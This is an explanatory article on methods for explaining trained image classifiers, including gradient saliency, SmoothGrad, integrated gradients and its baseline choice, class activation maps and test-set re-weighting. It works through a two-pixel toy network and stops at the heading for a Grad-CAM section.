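# Gradient saliency, class activation maps and distributional re-weighting: three ways to explain a trained neural network

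## Three questions about a trained image classifier

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "wolf" or "husky". Most are neural networks, which compute their outputs through long chains of simple arithmetic. Training adjusts the constants in that arithmetic, called weights, on labelled examples until the outputs mostly match the labels. A network can have millions of weights, and an engineer can't learn why it classified a photograph as "wolf" by reading through them. Post-hoc explanation methods try to explain the classification after training, without changing the network. Some models, such as short decision trees and linear formulas with a handful of terms, don't need these methods because a person can follow them directly.

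Suppose a network labels a photograph of a husky in the snow "wolf". An engineer might ask how much the wolf score would change if a given pixel became slightly brighter. Gradient saliency methods address this question with a pixel map, which holds one number for each pixel in the photograph. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed such maps for a network trained on 1.2 million images.

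The engineer might instead want to know which parts of the picture count towards "wolf" and which towards "husky". Class activation mapping, which Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) proposed in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, produces a coarser heatmap for one image and one class. In one photograph from the paper, the map for "dome" highlights the round upper part of a building, and the map for "palace" highlights the flat lower part.

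The engineer can also ask about groups of pictures instead of a single photograph, for instance whether the network makes more mistakes as snowy scenes become more common. The answer is a curve or a table for a population, such as the error rate plotted against the average amount of snow, and a heatmap can't provide it. Bachoc, Gamboa and colleagues (2018), in *Entropic Variable Projection for Model Explainability and Interretability*, draw such curves by distributional re-weighting, which means giving the cases of a test set unequal weights.

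### From pixels to a class score

A digital photograph is a grid of numbers. A convolutional layer slides a filter, a small grid of weights, across the photograph and computes a weighted sum of the pixels under it at each position. A simple non-linear function follows, often the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The output is another grid, called a feature map, with large values where the filter's pattern occurs. A layer has many filters, so it produces many feature maps, and the next layer applies its own filters to them. The maps usually shrink from layer to layer, but each cell still corresponds to a place in the photograph. In VGG, a well-known network, the maps of the last convolutional layer measure only 14 by 14 cells, according to *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016).

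The network then turns these maps into one score per class. Many designs use fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every cell, and the spatial arrangement disappears. Global average pooling is simpler. It replaces each feature map with its mean, and a final layer computes each class score as a weighted sum of the means, with separate weights for each class.

That weighted sum is the class's logit, its raw score. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total. The probabilities must add up to one, so the probability of "wolf" can rise merely because the husky logit has fallen. When Simonyan and colleagues searched for artificial images that would maximise a class's score, they optimised the logit so that the search would concentrate on that class. They found that optimising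 the probability gave less striking pictures.

A derivative measures local sensitivity. In an example from the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023), the red value of a single pixel goes from 232 to 233 while the rest of the image stays the same, and the cat score drops from 96.5% to 96.4%. As the change in the pixel shrinks towards zero, the ratio of the change in the score to the change in the pixel approaches the derivative of the score with respect to that pixel. Backpropagation, which also supplies derivatives during training, computes the derivatives for all pixels in one backward pass. A derivative describes the response to a very small change, so it gives no guarantee about what happens if the pixel turns black.

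Answering questions about populations starts with the test set, a collection of labelled images not used in training. Statisticians treat a test set of n cases as a probability distribution with weight 1/n on each case, called the empirical distribution. The ordinary error rate is an average under these equal weights, so two mistakes in ten images give 2 × 0.1 = 0.2. If the two misclassified images instead have a weight of 0.2 each and the other eight have 0.075 each, the weights still add up to one, but the error rate is 0.4, even though the images and the network's outputs are unchanged. The unequal weights represent a population in which images like those two are more common. Bachoc and colleagues use entropic projection to choose the weights, rather than picking them by hand as in this example. It keeps the new distribution as close to the original as the chosen change in the population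 allows.

### A network with two pixels

A network small enough to work through by hand makes the methods easier to compare. Its images have two pixels, each with one brightness value. The left pixel lies on the animal and the right pixel on the snow beside it. Two filters, each one pixel wide, turn an image x into two feature maps:

A1 = ReLU(x)

A2 = ReLU(x − 1)

A1 simply copies the brightness. A2 is zero up to a brightness of 1 and above that equals the excess. Global average pooling reduces A1 to its mean m1 and A2 to its mean m2, and the final layer computes two logits:

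wolf score = m1 + 2 m2

husky score = m1 + 0.4

Take the image (0.5, 2), a dim animal against bright snow.

| | Left pixel (animal) | Right pixel (snow) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.5 | 2 | m1 = 1.25 |
| A2 | 0 | 1 | m2 = 0.5 |

The wolf score is 1.25 + 2 × 0.5 = 2.25 and the husky score is 1.25 + 0.4 = 1.65. Softmax turns the gap of 0.6 into probabilities of about 65% for wolf and 35% for husky, so the network predicts wolf.

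The animals and the snow come from an experiment by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?* They hand-picked 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow in the background and no husky did, and trained a simple classifier on them. Its input features were the activations of an early layer of Google's Inception network. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow, or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose. Snow was a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the available data but not for the intended reason. Risser, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Identification and Mitigation of Machine Learning Algorithmic Biases*, cite the case as a typical example of undesired bias in image analysis, although Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin made the classifier bad on purpose to test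 whether people would notice.

### Other ways to divide the field

Pixels, regions and populations are not a standard taxonomy, and the categories overlap. Grad-CAM, the generalisation of class activation mapping by Selvaraju and colleagues, uses gradients to weight the feature maps, so it belongs as much to the gradient methods as to the class activation maps. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) lists the original class activation mapping under "layer gradient" methods too, although that version takes its weights directly from the final layer. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) includes class activation maps only where they derive from gradients. Separating class activation maps from pixel gradients is still useful in practice. Selvaraju and colleagues found that pixel-level visualisations show fine detail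 but look nearly the same for different classes, while class activation maps are coarse but differ clearly between classes.

Other papers classify explanation methods differently. *DocVCE* (2025), a paper on document images, separates feature attribution, concept-based explanations and counterfactuals. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) adds natural-language justifications as a fourth category. Under either scheme, saliency maps and class activation maps belong to the same category, and re-weighting a test set does not clearly belong to any.

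Several of these families fall outside the three questions:

- Surrogate methods such as LIME, the method of the husky paper, fit a simple model to the network's outputs on altered copies of one input, and present the simple model as the explanation.
- Shapley methods such as SHAP take a rule from cooperative game theory and credit each feature with its average contribution over all the orders in which the features could be added.
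- Concept methods such as TCAV measure how a class score changes along a direction inside the network that stands for a human concept, for example "striped", which the user defines with example images.
- Counterfactual methods look for a change to the input that would alter the decision.

A single kind of map can be used to answer several questions. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, argue that the field has never agreed on what saliency maps are for. They distinguish between "Why husky?", "Why husky and not shih-tzu?" and "Why dog?". Fur texture, for example, may distinguish a husky from a shih-tzu but not a dog from a cat. The same choice of question arises with the two-pixel network. A map of the wolf score may differ from a map of the wolf score minus the husky score, and a user who sees only the colours cannot tell which map it is.

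### One image or a whole population

Pixel maps and class activation maps are local explanations, meaning that each concerns one input. An explanation of why a bank rejected a particular person's loan is also local. Bachoc and colleagues call their method global because it measures the effect of a variable over all the test cases. They contrast it in this respect with LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients (a saliency method that averages gradients along a path from a reference image).

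The word "global" has more than one meaning. For Mucsányi and colleagues, a global explanation gives an understanding of the whole system, from which one can also work out individual cases. Their example is an epidemic model whose few equations determine everything it does. A re-weighting curve is global in a much weaker sense, because it reports averages. Someone who knows that errors rise with snow still does not know what went wrong in one particular photograph. Conversely, a thousand heatmaps explain a thousand individual cases, but they support a claim about the population only once somebody has found a sound way to summarise them.

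All of these methods also treat the training data as fixed. Mucsányi and colleagues point out that a prediction depends on the test image and, through the weights, on every training image, so one can also trace a prediction back to particular training images. Tracing predictions this way is a separate line of research.

### Weights that explain and weights that repair

Re-weighting can be used to explain a network or to repair one, and the two uses are easy to confuse. Bachoc and colleagues explain a network by attaching weights to test cases. The network stays fixed, and the weights only determine how much each of its outputs counts in an average. An engineer who wants to repair a network attaches weights to the training cases, so that mistakes on a neglected group count more, and then retrains, which produces a different network.

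Repairing a classifier by re-weighting does not always work. Risser and colleagues studied EuroSAT, a set of 27,000 satellite images of which about 3% have a blue haze that can make land resemble water. They trained networks to tell rivers from highways on 3,750 images, 123 of them bluish, and the networks made considerably more errors on the bluish images than on the others. The team then re-weighted the training loss to equalise the rate of positive decisions between the two groups, but the gap in error rates hardly changed. They concluded that the scheme targets unequal decisions, whereas the problem was unequal errors. Taking a network already trained on a large general image collection and adjusting all its layers helped far more.

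The same weights can also do both jobs. In *Entropic Projection Alignment*, Amoukou, Albini and colleagues (2026) start with labelled data and an unlabelled sample from a new population. They weight the labelled cases so that selected statistics match the new population, then use the weights to estimate the model's error there, identify the variables behind the shift, and improve the model. They contrast this with the work of Bachoc and colleagues, who ask a hypothetical question (what if the mean of this variable were higher?) and have no actual target population to match. Amoukou and colleagues restrict themselves to data whose variables are individually meaningful, such as the columns of a table. Single pixels are not, so for photographs someone must first add a meaningful variable, such as the amount of snow in each picture.

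### Faithfulness, localisation and plausibility

People praise explanations for at least three virtues, including faithfulness and plausibility. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation reflects what the model actually uses, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to a person. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warn against confusing the two. They wrote about language models, but the warning applies to images as well. They imagine a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge will rely on reasoning the model never used, which may be worse than having no explanation. They also conclude that human judgement cannot test faithfulness, because people who could tell whether the explanation was right would already understand the model and would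 not need an explanation.

Localisation is the overlap between a heatmap and a region that a person has marked, such as the outline of an animal or a tumour. The pointing game, a common measure, counts a hit when the hottest pixel lies inside the marked region. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, treats localisation as a form of plausibility because people expect to find the evidence in the marked region. The two are still worth separating, because a computer can score localisation against marks drawn in advance, while plausibility depends on the person judging the heatmap.

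Good localisation is weak evidence of faithfulness. On the image (0.5, 2), an annotator would mark the left pixel, where the animal is. A heatmap that always highlights the left pixel would then get a perfect localisation score, even though it can be drawn without running the network. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) notes that a map can be well placed but unfaithful, or faithful but badly placed because the model relies on the surroundings. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) discusses a brain tumour dataset in which earlier work had predicted the type of tumour from parts of the image outside the tumour. If a classifier had learned those cues, a heatmap centred on the tumour would look right but misrepresent what the classifier used.

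Nobody should expect perfect faithfulness either. Selvaraju and colleagues note that a fully faithful explanation would arguably be the entire description of the model, which no one could read. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) advises researchers not to claim faithfulness at all while there is no ground truth to check it against. But Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, and ask whether a method is faithful enough to be useful for a given model, task or type of input.

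## Gradient saliency: which pixels the score is sensitive to

Gradient saliency maps a whole photograph in a single backward pass. It needs no extra layers and no labels showing where the object is. It works on any model whose score has a derivative, and the map has the same resolution as the photograph.

### From molecules to photographs

The approach predates modern image networks. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) measured which features most influenced a classifier's decision about a single case. Their explanation vector is the gradient of the predicted class probability at that case. A positive entry means that slightly increasing the feature makes the class more probable, and a larger entry means a stronger effect. Some classifiers output only a label, which has no useful derivative, so they fitted a smooth probability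 model to the classifier's labels and differentiated that instead.

Their main test came from drug discovery. They trained a model on 2,000 chemical compounds to predict whether a compound causes mutations in DNA, using counts of 142 molecular fragments as features, and computed explanation vectors for 4,512 other compounds. Chemists already knew that ten of the fragments cause mutations and five protect against them. Nine of the ten had positive gradients. When the team ranked all 142 fragments by mean gradient, the five protective ones came near the bottom, with an average rank of 138. The vectors also showed an exception that an average over all compounds would have hidden. Fragments called epoxides usually make a compound mutagenic, but they don't have this effect in steroids, and there their gradients were just below zero.

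Simonyan and colleagues justified the use of gradients on deep image networks by comparison with a linear model. If the score is S(x) = w · x + b, the size of each weight in w shows how much the corresponding pixel matters. A deep network's score is not linear, but a first-order Taylor expansion around a particular image x0 approximates it with a linear function:

S(x) ≈ S(x0) + g · (x − x0)

Here g is the gradient at x0 and takes the place of the weights. The approximation is good for images very close to x0 but can be poor for others. A colour photograph has three derivatives per pixel, one each for red, green and blue. Simonyan and colleagues kept the one with the largest absolute value.

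They expected the pixels with large derivatives to lie on the object, and entered the method in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest. A saliency map may cover only the most distinctive part of an object, so they used a colour segmentation algorithm to extend the bright regions to the rest of it, then drew a box around the result. With five guesses per image, the error rate was 46.4%. The winner, trained on marked object locations, had an error rate of 29.9%, but the team's own entry from the year before, also trained on marked locations, had one of 50.0%. The gradients of a network trained only on class labels evidently contain a good deal of information about where objects are.

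### Gradients in the two-pixel network

In the two-pixel network, the wolf score is m1 + 2 m2 and the image is (0.5, 2), a dim animal beside bright snow. Each pixel has a weight of 0.5 in the mean m1, so a small increase in either pixel's brightness raises the score through m1 at a rate of 0.5. The snow pixel is also above 1, the threshold for the second filter to respond, which adds 2 × 0.5 = 1 to its rate. The wolf gradient is therefore (0.5, 1.5), so the score is three times as sensitive to the snow as to the animal.

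The husky score is m1 + 0.4, with a gradient of (0.5, 0.5). Subtracting this from the wolf gradient gives (0, 1), the gradient of the gap between the two scores. Making the animal slightly brighter raises both scores equally, so the gap doesn't change. The definition of Baehrens and colleagues, which uses the probability, leads to the same conclusion. With two classes, the gradient of the wolf probability p is p(1 − p) times the gradient of the gap. Here p is about 65%, so the explanation vector is roughly (0, 0.23). On the same image, the animal therefore has a third of the snow's sensitivity under one founding definition and none under the other.

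Neither gradient shows how much of the score a pixel accounts for. In a linear model, a feature's contribution is its weight times its value, which suggests multiplying the gradient by the input. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes this product as a first-order estimate of how much the output would change if the input were set to zero. For the toy image, it gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the animal and 1.5 × 2 = 3 for the snow. These add up to 3.25, but turning the whole image black lowers the wolf score by 2.25, from 2.25 to zero.

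The excess comes from the snow. The estimate assumes a slope of 1.5 all the way down to black, but below a brightness of 1 the slope is only 0.5, so blackening the snow pixel lowers the score by 2, not 3. The gradient can also underestimate a change. It predicts that brightening the animal from 0.5 to 2 will add 0.75 to the score, but this actually adds 1.75. Both errors arise because a gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes, not larger ones such as blackening a pixel.

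Multiplying by the input also tends to make a map look sharper, but some of the sharpness may come from edges in the photograph itself (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017, *SmoothGrad*). If black has the value zero, black pixels never appear in the map, even when a network correctly recognises a black ball on a white background.

### Saturation

A gradient can be zero for a feature on which the whole output depends. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the one-input example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1, a flattening known as saturation. At x = 2 the derivative is zero, even though x is the only input and setting it to 0 would bring the output down to 0.

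A gradient can be zero for an input that matters, and removing features one at a time does not always reveal this. In an example from *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), the output grows with the sum of two inputs until the sum reaches 1, then stays constant. When both inputs equal 1, both derivatives are zero, and deleting either input has no effect because the other is enough to keep the output at its maximum.

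Saturation is common in real networks. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) measured it in Google's Inception network by scaling photographs down towards black. For most of them, the score changed little between a fifth of the original brightness and full brightness. The softmax function explains part of this, since a probability cannot rise above 1. In the two-class case, the gradient contains the factor p(1 − p), which shrinks to about 0.001 when p is 99.9%. But the logits levelled off too, so using them instead does not avoid the problem.

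Baehrens and colleagues had already discussed the zero gradient at the centre of a cluster of similar cases, where the class probability peaks. They suggested using the second derivatives there to find the axis along which the probability changes fastest. They conceded that a gradient method cannot give a meaningful explanation if the probability is flat over a whole region, because the second derivatives are then zero too.

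### Speckled maps and SmoothGrad

On real photographs, raw gradient maps look speckled, with bright pixels scattered over the object and the background. Smilkov and colleagues considered two explanations. One is that the scattered pixels may be important to the network, in which case the map is accurate. The other is that the derivative may fluctuate over changes in the input that are too small to matter. This happens mildly in the toy network, where the wolf gradient of a pixel is 0.5 at a brightness of 0.95 and 1.5 at a brightness of 1.05. A deep network has a vast number of such kinks.

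To test the second explanation, they moved in small steps from a photograph to a copy with noise so faint that a person could not tell the two apart. The network classified every image in the sequence correctly, but the derivatives for a single pixel changed considerably. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017) describes a possible cause. As plain feedforward networks get deeper, their gradients increasingly resemble white noise, and skip connections, which carry signals past some of the layers, greatly reduce the effect. But that analysis applies to networks before training, so it doesn't show how much of the speckle in a trained network's map has this cause.

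SmoothGrad, the remedy from Smilkov and colleagues, averages the fluctuations away. It makes n copies of the image, adds fresh random noise to each, computes a gradient map for every copy and takes the mean:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) × sum of M(x + noise)

where M is the ordinary gradient map. If half of the noisy copies put a toy pixel just above 1 and half just below, its smoothed gradient is 1.0. The team got the best-looking maps with a noise level of 10% to 20% of the image's brightness range, and saw little change beyond 50 copies. The same averaging works with other gradient methods, at the price of one backward pass per copy.

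The evidence that SmoothGrad improves explanations is mostly visual. Its developers inspected a random sample of 200 images and judged its maps consistently more coherent than raw gradients or integrated gradients, but they acknowledged that they had no ground truth to check the maps against. If the network relies on scattered pixels, a smoother map is easier to read but less accurate.

The added noise also creates new noise, because it can push pixels outside the valid range. In the toy image, noise of −0.6 takes the animal pixel from 0.5 to −0.1, a brightness no photograph contains, and the gradient there is zero. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes much of the noise that remains after smoothing to such samples, and puts their share as high as 12.6% in a simple experiment.

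Display settings also affect how readable a map is. Smilkov and colleagues found that a few pixels with extreme gradients can leave the rest of a map almost black, so they capped values at the 99th percentile. For ImageNet photographs, they got clearer pictures by taking absolute values, perhaps because a dark ball on a bright background has negative gradients and a white ball on a dark background has positive ones. However, taking absolute values hides whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the class score.

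### Guided backpropagation

Guided backpropagation produces sharper pictures by changing the backward pass. In ordinary backpropagation, a ReLU passes a gradient back only if its input was positive. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, made the ReLU block negative gradients as well. This removes the signals from neurons that would lower the activation under study. Springenberg and colleagues designed the rule to visualise what neurons in the higher layers respond to, and acknowledged that it computes "an imputed version" of the gradient rather than the true one.

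In the toy network, the gradient of husky minus wolf is (0, −1), so brighter snow counts against "husky". Guided backpropagation blocks this negative signal at the second filter and returns (0, 0), a blank map. In a visual comparison, Smilkov and colleagues found that guided backpropagation gave the sharpest maps but often failed on images with uniform backgrounds. It also seemed the worst at separating two objects of different classes in one image. A sharp outline can come from the photograph's own edges, which is one reason researchers check maps with randomisation tests.

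### Integrated gradients and its axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues started from a difficulty with evaluation. When a map looks wrong, the fault may lie with the network or with the explanation method, and they could not find an experiment that reliably separated the two. So they wrote down properties that any sound attribution method should have, and looked for a method that had them. Three are central:

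- Sensitivity: if the input and a reference input, called the baseline, differ in one feature and get different outputs, that feature must receive a non-zero attribution.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every input must get the same attributions, however their internal layers differ.
- Completeness: the attributions must add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline.

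Gradients fail the first requirement because of saturation. They meet the second, implementation invariance, because a derivative depends only on the function. In the toy network, computing the second filter from the first, as ReLU(A1 − 1), would change neither the outputs nor the gradients. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which pass contributions back layer by layer, avoid saturation but can give different results for equivalent networks. Implementation invariance is not rare, though. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists SmoothGrad and SHAP among the methods that have it.

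Integrated gradients has all three properties. It moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x, collects the gradient at every point, and multiplies the average by the distance travelled. For pixel i:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫ ∂S/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα, with α running from 0 to 1

With a black baseline in the two-pixel network, the animal pixel goes from 0 to 0.5 with a constant slope of 0.5, so its attribution is 0.25. The snow pixel goes from 0 to 2. Its slope is 0.5 for the first half of the path and 1.5 for the second half, an average of 1, so its attribution is 2 × 1 = 2. The two attributions add up to 2.25, the wolf score. Attributions always add up to the total change in the score, because they sum the small changes along the path. The method also solves the one-input saturation example. The slope of f is 1 for half of the path and 0 for the other half, so x receives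 2 × 0.5 = 1.

A computer replaces the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points. With only one point, at the input itself, the result is gradient times input, and the snow gets 3. With three points it gets 2.33, much closer to 2. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5%. If the attributions don't add up to the difference in scores, as completeness requires, the sum needs more points.

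The axioms rule out some methods but don't determine a single one, because other paths from baseline to input also satisfy completeness, sensitivity and implementation invariance. The straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable features equally, but averages over several paths, such as the Shapley value, can do so too. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, because it is the smaller one along the straight line, while the Shapley method gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues thought it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either answer.

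The method has revealed real faults. In a network that classified questions by the type of answer they call for, the attributions showed that the network treated the name "charles" as a cue for a yes/no question. In a chemistry network, several atoms received identical attributions despite having different neighbours. The team found that the architecture did not fully combine the atom and bond features, so the network could not tell those atoms apart. The second case is especially convincing because the team confirmed the fault in the architecture itself, without relying on how the map looked.

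### The choice of baseline

The main objection to integrated gradients is that its attributions depend on the baseline, and there is no agreed way to choose one. The rows below show this dependence for the toy image. Each uses a different baseline with the same network, and all satisfy completeness.

| Baseline | Animal pixel | Snow pixel | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0, 0) | 0.25 | 2 | 2.25 |
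| Grey (1, 1) | −0.25 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| White (2, 2) | −1.75 | 0 | −1.75 |

With a black baseline, the snow accounts for most of the wolf score. With a white baseline, the snow pixel is the same in the image and the baseline, so it gets no attribution. The image scores lower than the white baseline, and the method attributes the whole difference to the dim animal. An engineer looking for the snow shortcut would find it in the black-baseline map but miss it in the white-baseline map.

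*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) demonstrates this blindness on photographs, where pixels of the baseline's colour get no attribution even when they belong to the main object. In its medical example, a model has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous, and a patient's level is zero. With a baseline of zero, blood sugar gets no attribution for the prediction of high risk, although that level would be fatal.

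Sundararajan and colleagues had advised choosing a baseline that has a score near zero, so that the attributions divide up the score itself, and that carries no signal. The second condition rules out, for example, a photograph of a microscope altered imperceptibly until its elephant score is zero, because attributions measured against it would partly reflect the microscope. For object recognition they recommended a black image, and noted that random noise also carries no signal. They also saw some blindness as intended, since a method that compares an input with an absence should give no credit to whatever is absent. That reply works only if the baseline colour represents absence, and black plainly doesn't in a photograph of a black dog or a night sky.

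The 2020 article goes through the alternatives. A baseline that differs as much as possible from the input avoids the blindness, but it contains a lot of information about the image, so it represents missing information poorly. A blurred copy looks like missing information to a person, but it gives more weight to fine detail than to smooth areas. Random noise has no preferred colour, but some of its pixels will match the image by chance. Averaging over many baselines, a method called expected gradients, removes the effect of these chance matches, but the choice of distribution then needs justifying, as the choice of a single baseline did. In the toy network, averaging over the black and white rows gives (−0.75, 1), and it is hard to say what those numbers measure.

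Work from 2026 disagrees about how serious the problem is. In *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, Cui and Fan (2026) argue that every gradient method has a baseline, whether or not its users state one, so integrated gradients deserves credit for making it explicit. They defend the all-zero input by arguing that people and models both understand images through pixel values, whose natural reference is zero. An object detector still outputs boxes and class scores for a black image, and they take those outputs as the reference for everything else. Their proposal gives analysts a common convention, but it doesn't establish that a network treats zero as an absence. For example, Simonyan and colleagues subtracted the average from their training images, so an all-zero input to their network was the average training image, not a black one.

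Boundary-based methods use the network to find a reference, so the analyst doesn't have to pick one. They alter the input until the network's decision changes, and collect gradients on the way. *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer* (Yavari, Mohamadi and colleagues, 2025) introduced a version that perturbs the coarse shapes and fine details of an image separately. In tests that revealed the highest-ranked pixels first and tracked how fast the score rose, it beat the best earlier method on four of five architectures, by up to 15.4%. However, it has weaker guarantees, because completeness holds only approximately and the team could not establish sensitivity.

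The path between baseline and input is also a choice. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, blame much of the speckle in integrated gradients on the straight line, which brings in fine texture and large shapes at the same rate. Their path brings in the large shapes first. The resulting maps are cleaner and still satisfy completeness, but the team acknowledges that neither path guarantees a faithful map. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and ask researchers to report the baseline and the path with every heatmap. Trying several baselines is better still. If the snow is prominent against black, grey and blurred baselines, the finding depends much less on any one of them.

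### Transformers and language-model tokens

Gradient methods also work on transformers, the architecture behind current language models and many image models. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) lists recent uses of backward attribution, including correcting spurious cues in vision models and finding the components of a language model that retrieve information from its context. Transformers raise a new difficulty because their attention layers compute, for each input, how much every position should draw on every other, so a gradient mixes the effect of the content with the effect of changed attention. When the paper's method was applied to a vision transformer, the localisation score was 0.711 with the attention pattern held fixed and 0.624 with the full gradient passing through the attention layers.

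A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a long list of numbers called an embedding. Gradient saliency uses the embedding because a word can't be changed by a small amount the way a pixel can. The derivative of an output with respect to the embedding is a vector with one entry per number, and its magnitude gives a single influence score for the token. A slightly changed embedding usually doesn't match any actual word, so the score measures sensitivity and does not predict the effect of using a different word.

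*Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) compares three versions of this score. Semantic Scope differentiates the logit of one chosen next token, much as Simonyan and colleagues differentiated a class score. Fisher Scope finds the tokens that most change the model's whole distribution over possible next tokens, and Temperature Scope finds those that most affect its confidence. Each needs one backward pass, which took 0.027 seconds in one example, compared with 0.069 seconds for the forward pass. When a small LLaMA model predicted the word "liberal" for a person in a prompt, Semantic Scope highlighted "Columbia", and for "conservative" it highlighted "the South".

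To test each method, the team replaced the embeddings of its top-ranked 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zeros and measured how far the log-probability of the correct next token fell. They tested six models with between one and four billion parameters on LAMBADA, where the last word of a passage depends on distant clues, and on a set of German-English translations. A larger fall, which gives a more negative score, is better.

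| Method | LLaMA-3.2 1B, LAMBADA | Gemma-3 1B, LAMBADA | Gemma-3 4B, translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | −0.26 | −0.42 | −0.18 |
| Integrated gradients | −1.19 | −0.69 | −1.34 |
| Input times gradient | −1.28 | −1.56 | −1.17 |
| Semantic Scope | −1.30 | −1.64 | −1.06 |
| Temperature Scope | −1.32 | −1.66 | −0.99 |
| Fisher Scope | −1.32 | −1.67 | −1.20 |

Fisher or Temperature Scope significantly outperformed the best established method in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. Some of the margins are tiny, as in the first column, and integrated gradients did clearly better on translation with the largest Gemma model. Even Semantic Scope, which is a plain gradient until the final step of taking its length, beat integrated gradients in 7 of the 12, so satisfying more axioms doesn't guarantee a better score on this test. But the comparison may be a little unfair to integrated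 gradients. Liu and colleagues computed it with 20 points along the path, whereas Sundararajan and colleagues needed 100 to 1,000 for their translation network because it was strongly non-linear.

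## Class activation maps: which regions support which class

Class activation maps explain a score using a late convolutional layer, rather than tracing it back to the input as pixel gradients do. A feature map in such a layer may respond to something a person would recognise, such as an animal's head, and its cells still correspond to places in the photograph. Selvaraju and colleagues chose the last convolutional layers for this reason, since earlier layers respond to simpler patterns and fully connected layers discard location. Zhou and colleagues also cite earlier findings that units in these layers come to act as object detectors, even though the training data doesn't include the objects' locations.

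The feature maps show where each feature occurs, and the classifier's weights show how much it counts for each class. Combining them gives a map of the evidence for one class. All classes share the same feature maps but have different weights, so their evidence maps can differ. Selvaraju and colleagues tried this on a network that answers questions about photographs, asking it "What color is the fire hydrant?" The map for the answer "red" highlighted the red lower part of the hydrant, and the map for "yellow" highlighted its yellow cap.

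### The original class activation map

The original method only works on networks that end in global average pooling followed by one linear layer. Write A_k(i) for the activation of feature map k in cell i, Z for the number of cells, and w_k for the weight that connects feature map k to the chosen class. The class score is a weighted sum of means:

S = sum over k of w_k × (1/Z) × sum over i of A_k(i)

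The order of the two sums makes no difference, so the score is also a mean over cells:

S = (1/Z) × sum over i of M(i), where M(i) = sum over k of w_k × A_k(i)

M is the class activation map. Its mean equals the class score, so each cell adds its value divided by Z to the score. This equality leaves out any bias term in the final layer, because a bias has no location. Zhou and colleagues set the bias to zero after finding that it hardly affected accuracy.

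In the two-pixel network, the weights for A1 and A2 are 1 and 2 for "wolf", and 1 and 0 for "husky". On the image (0.5, 2), A1 is (0.5, 2) and A2 is (0, 1), which gives these maps:

| | Animal | Snow | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf map | 0.5 | 4 | 2.25 |
| Husky map | 0.5 | 2 | 1.25 |
| Wolf map minus husky map | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The mean of the wolf map is the wolf score, 2.25. The mean of the husky map is 1.25, and adding the constant 0.4 gives the husky score, 1.65. Dividing each value in the wolf map by two, the number of cells, gives 0.25 for the animal and 2 for the snow, the same attributions as integrated gradients with a black baseline. The two methods agree here because each cell in the toy network depends on a single pixel and both filters output zero on black. In a real network, a cell in a late layer depends on a patch of the photograph much larger than its own square. The cell's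 contribution to the score is still exact, but the evidence for it may lie some distance from that square.

The main drawback of class activation maps is that they require a particular architecture. Zhou and colleagues therefore removed the last layers of three networks, added a convolutional layer with 1,024 filters and a pooling layer, and retrained the modified networks. The share of ImageNet photographs whose correct class was not among the top five predictions rose from 11.4% to 12.2% for VGG and from 11.3% to 13.2% for GoogLeNet.

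Class activation maps localised objects better than pixel gradients did. Each box enclosed the largest connected patch of cells above 20% of the map's maximum. With five guesses per image, the modified VGG had a localisation error of 45.1%, compared with 51.5% for boxes drawn from the ordinary VGG's pixel gradients. On the official test set, the best network using these maps reached 37.1% with a more elaborate rule for choosing boxes. Networks trained on marked boxes had lower errors, 34.2% for the older AlexNet and 26.7% for GoogLeNet.

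The maps also depend on average pooling. With max pooling, only the strongest cell counts, so training gives the network no reason to respond to the rest of the object. When Zhou and colleagues switched GoogLeNet to max pooling, localisation error rose from 43.0% to 45.3%, while classification error hardly changed.

### Grad-CAM

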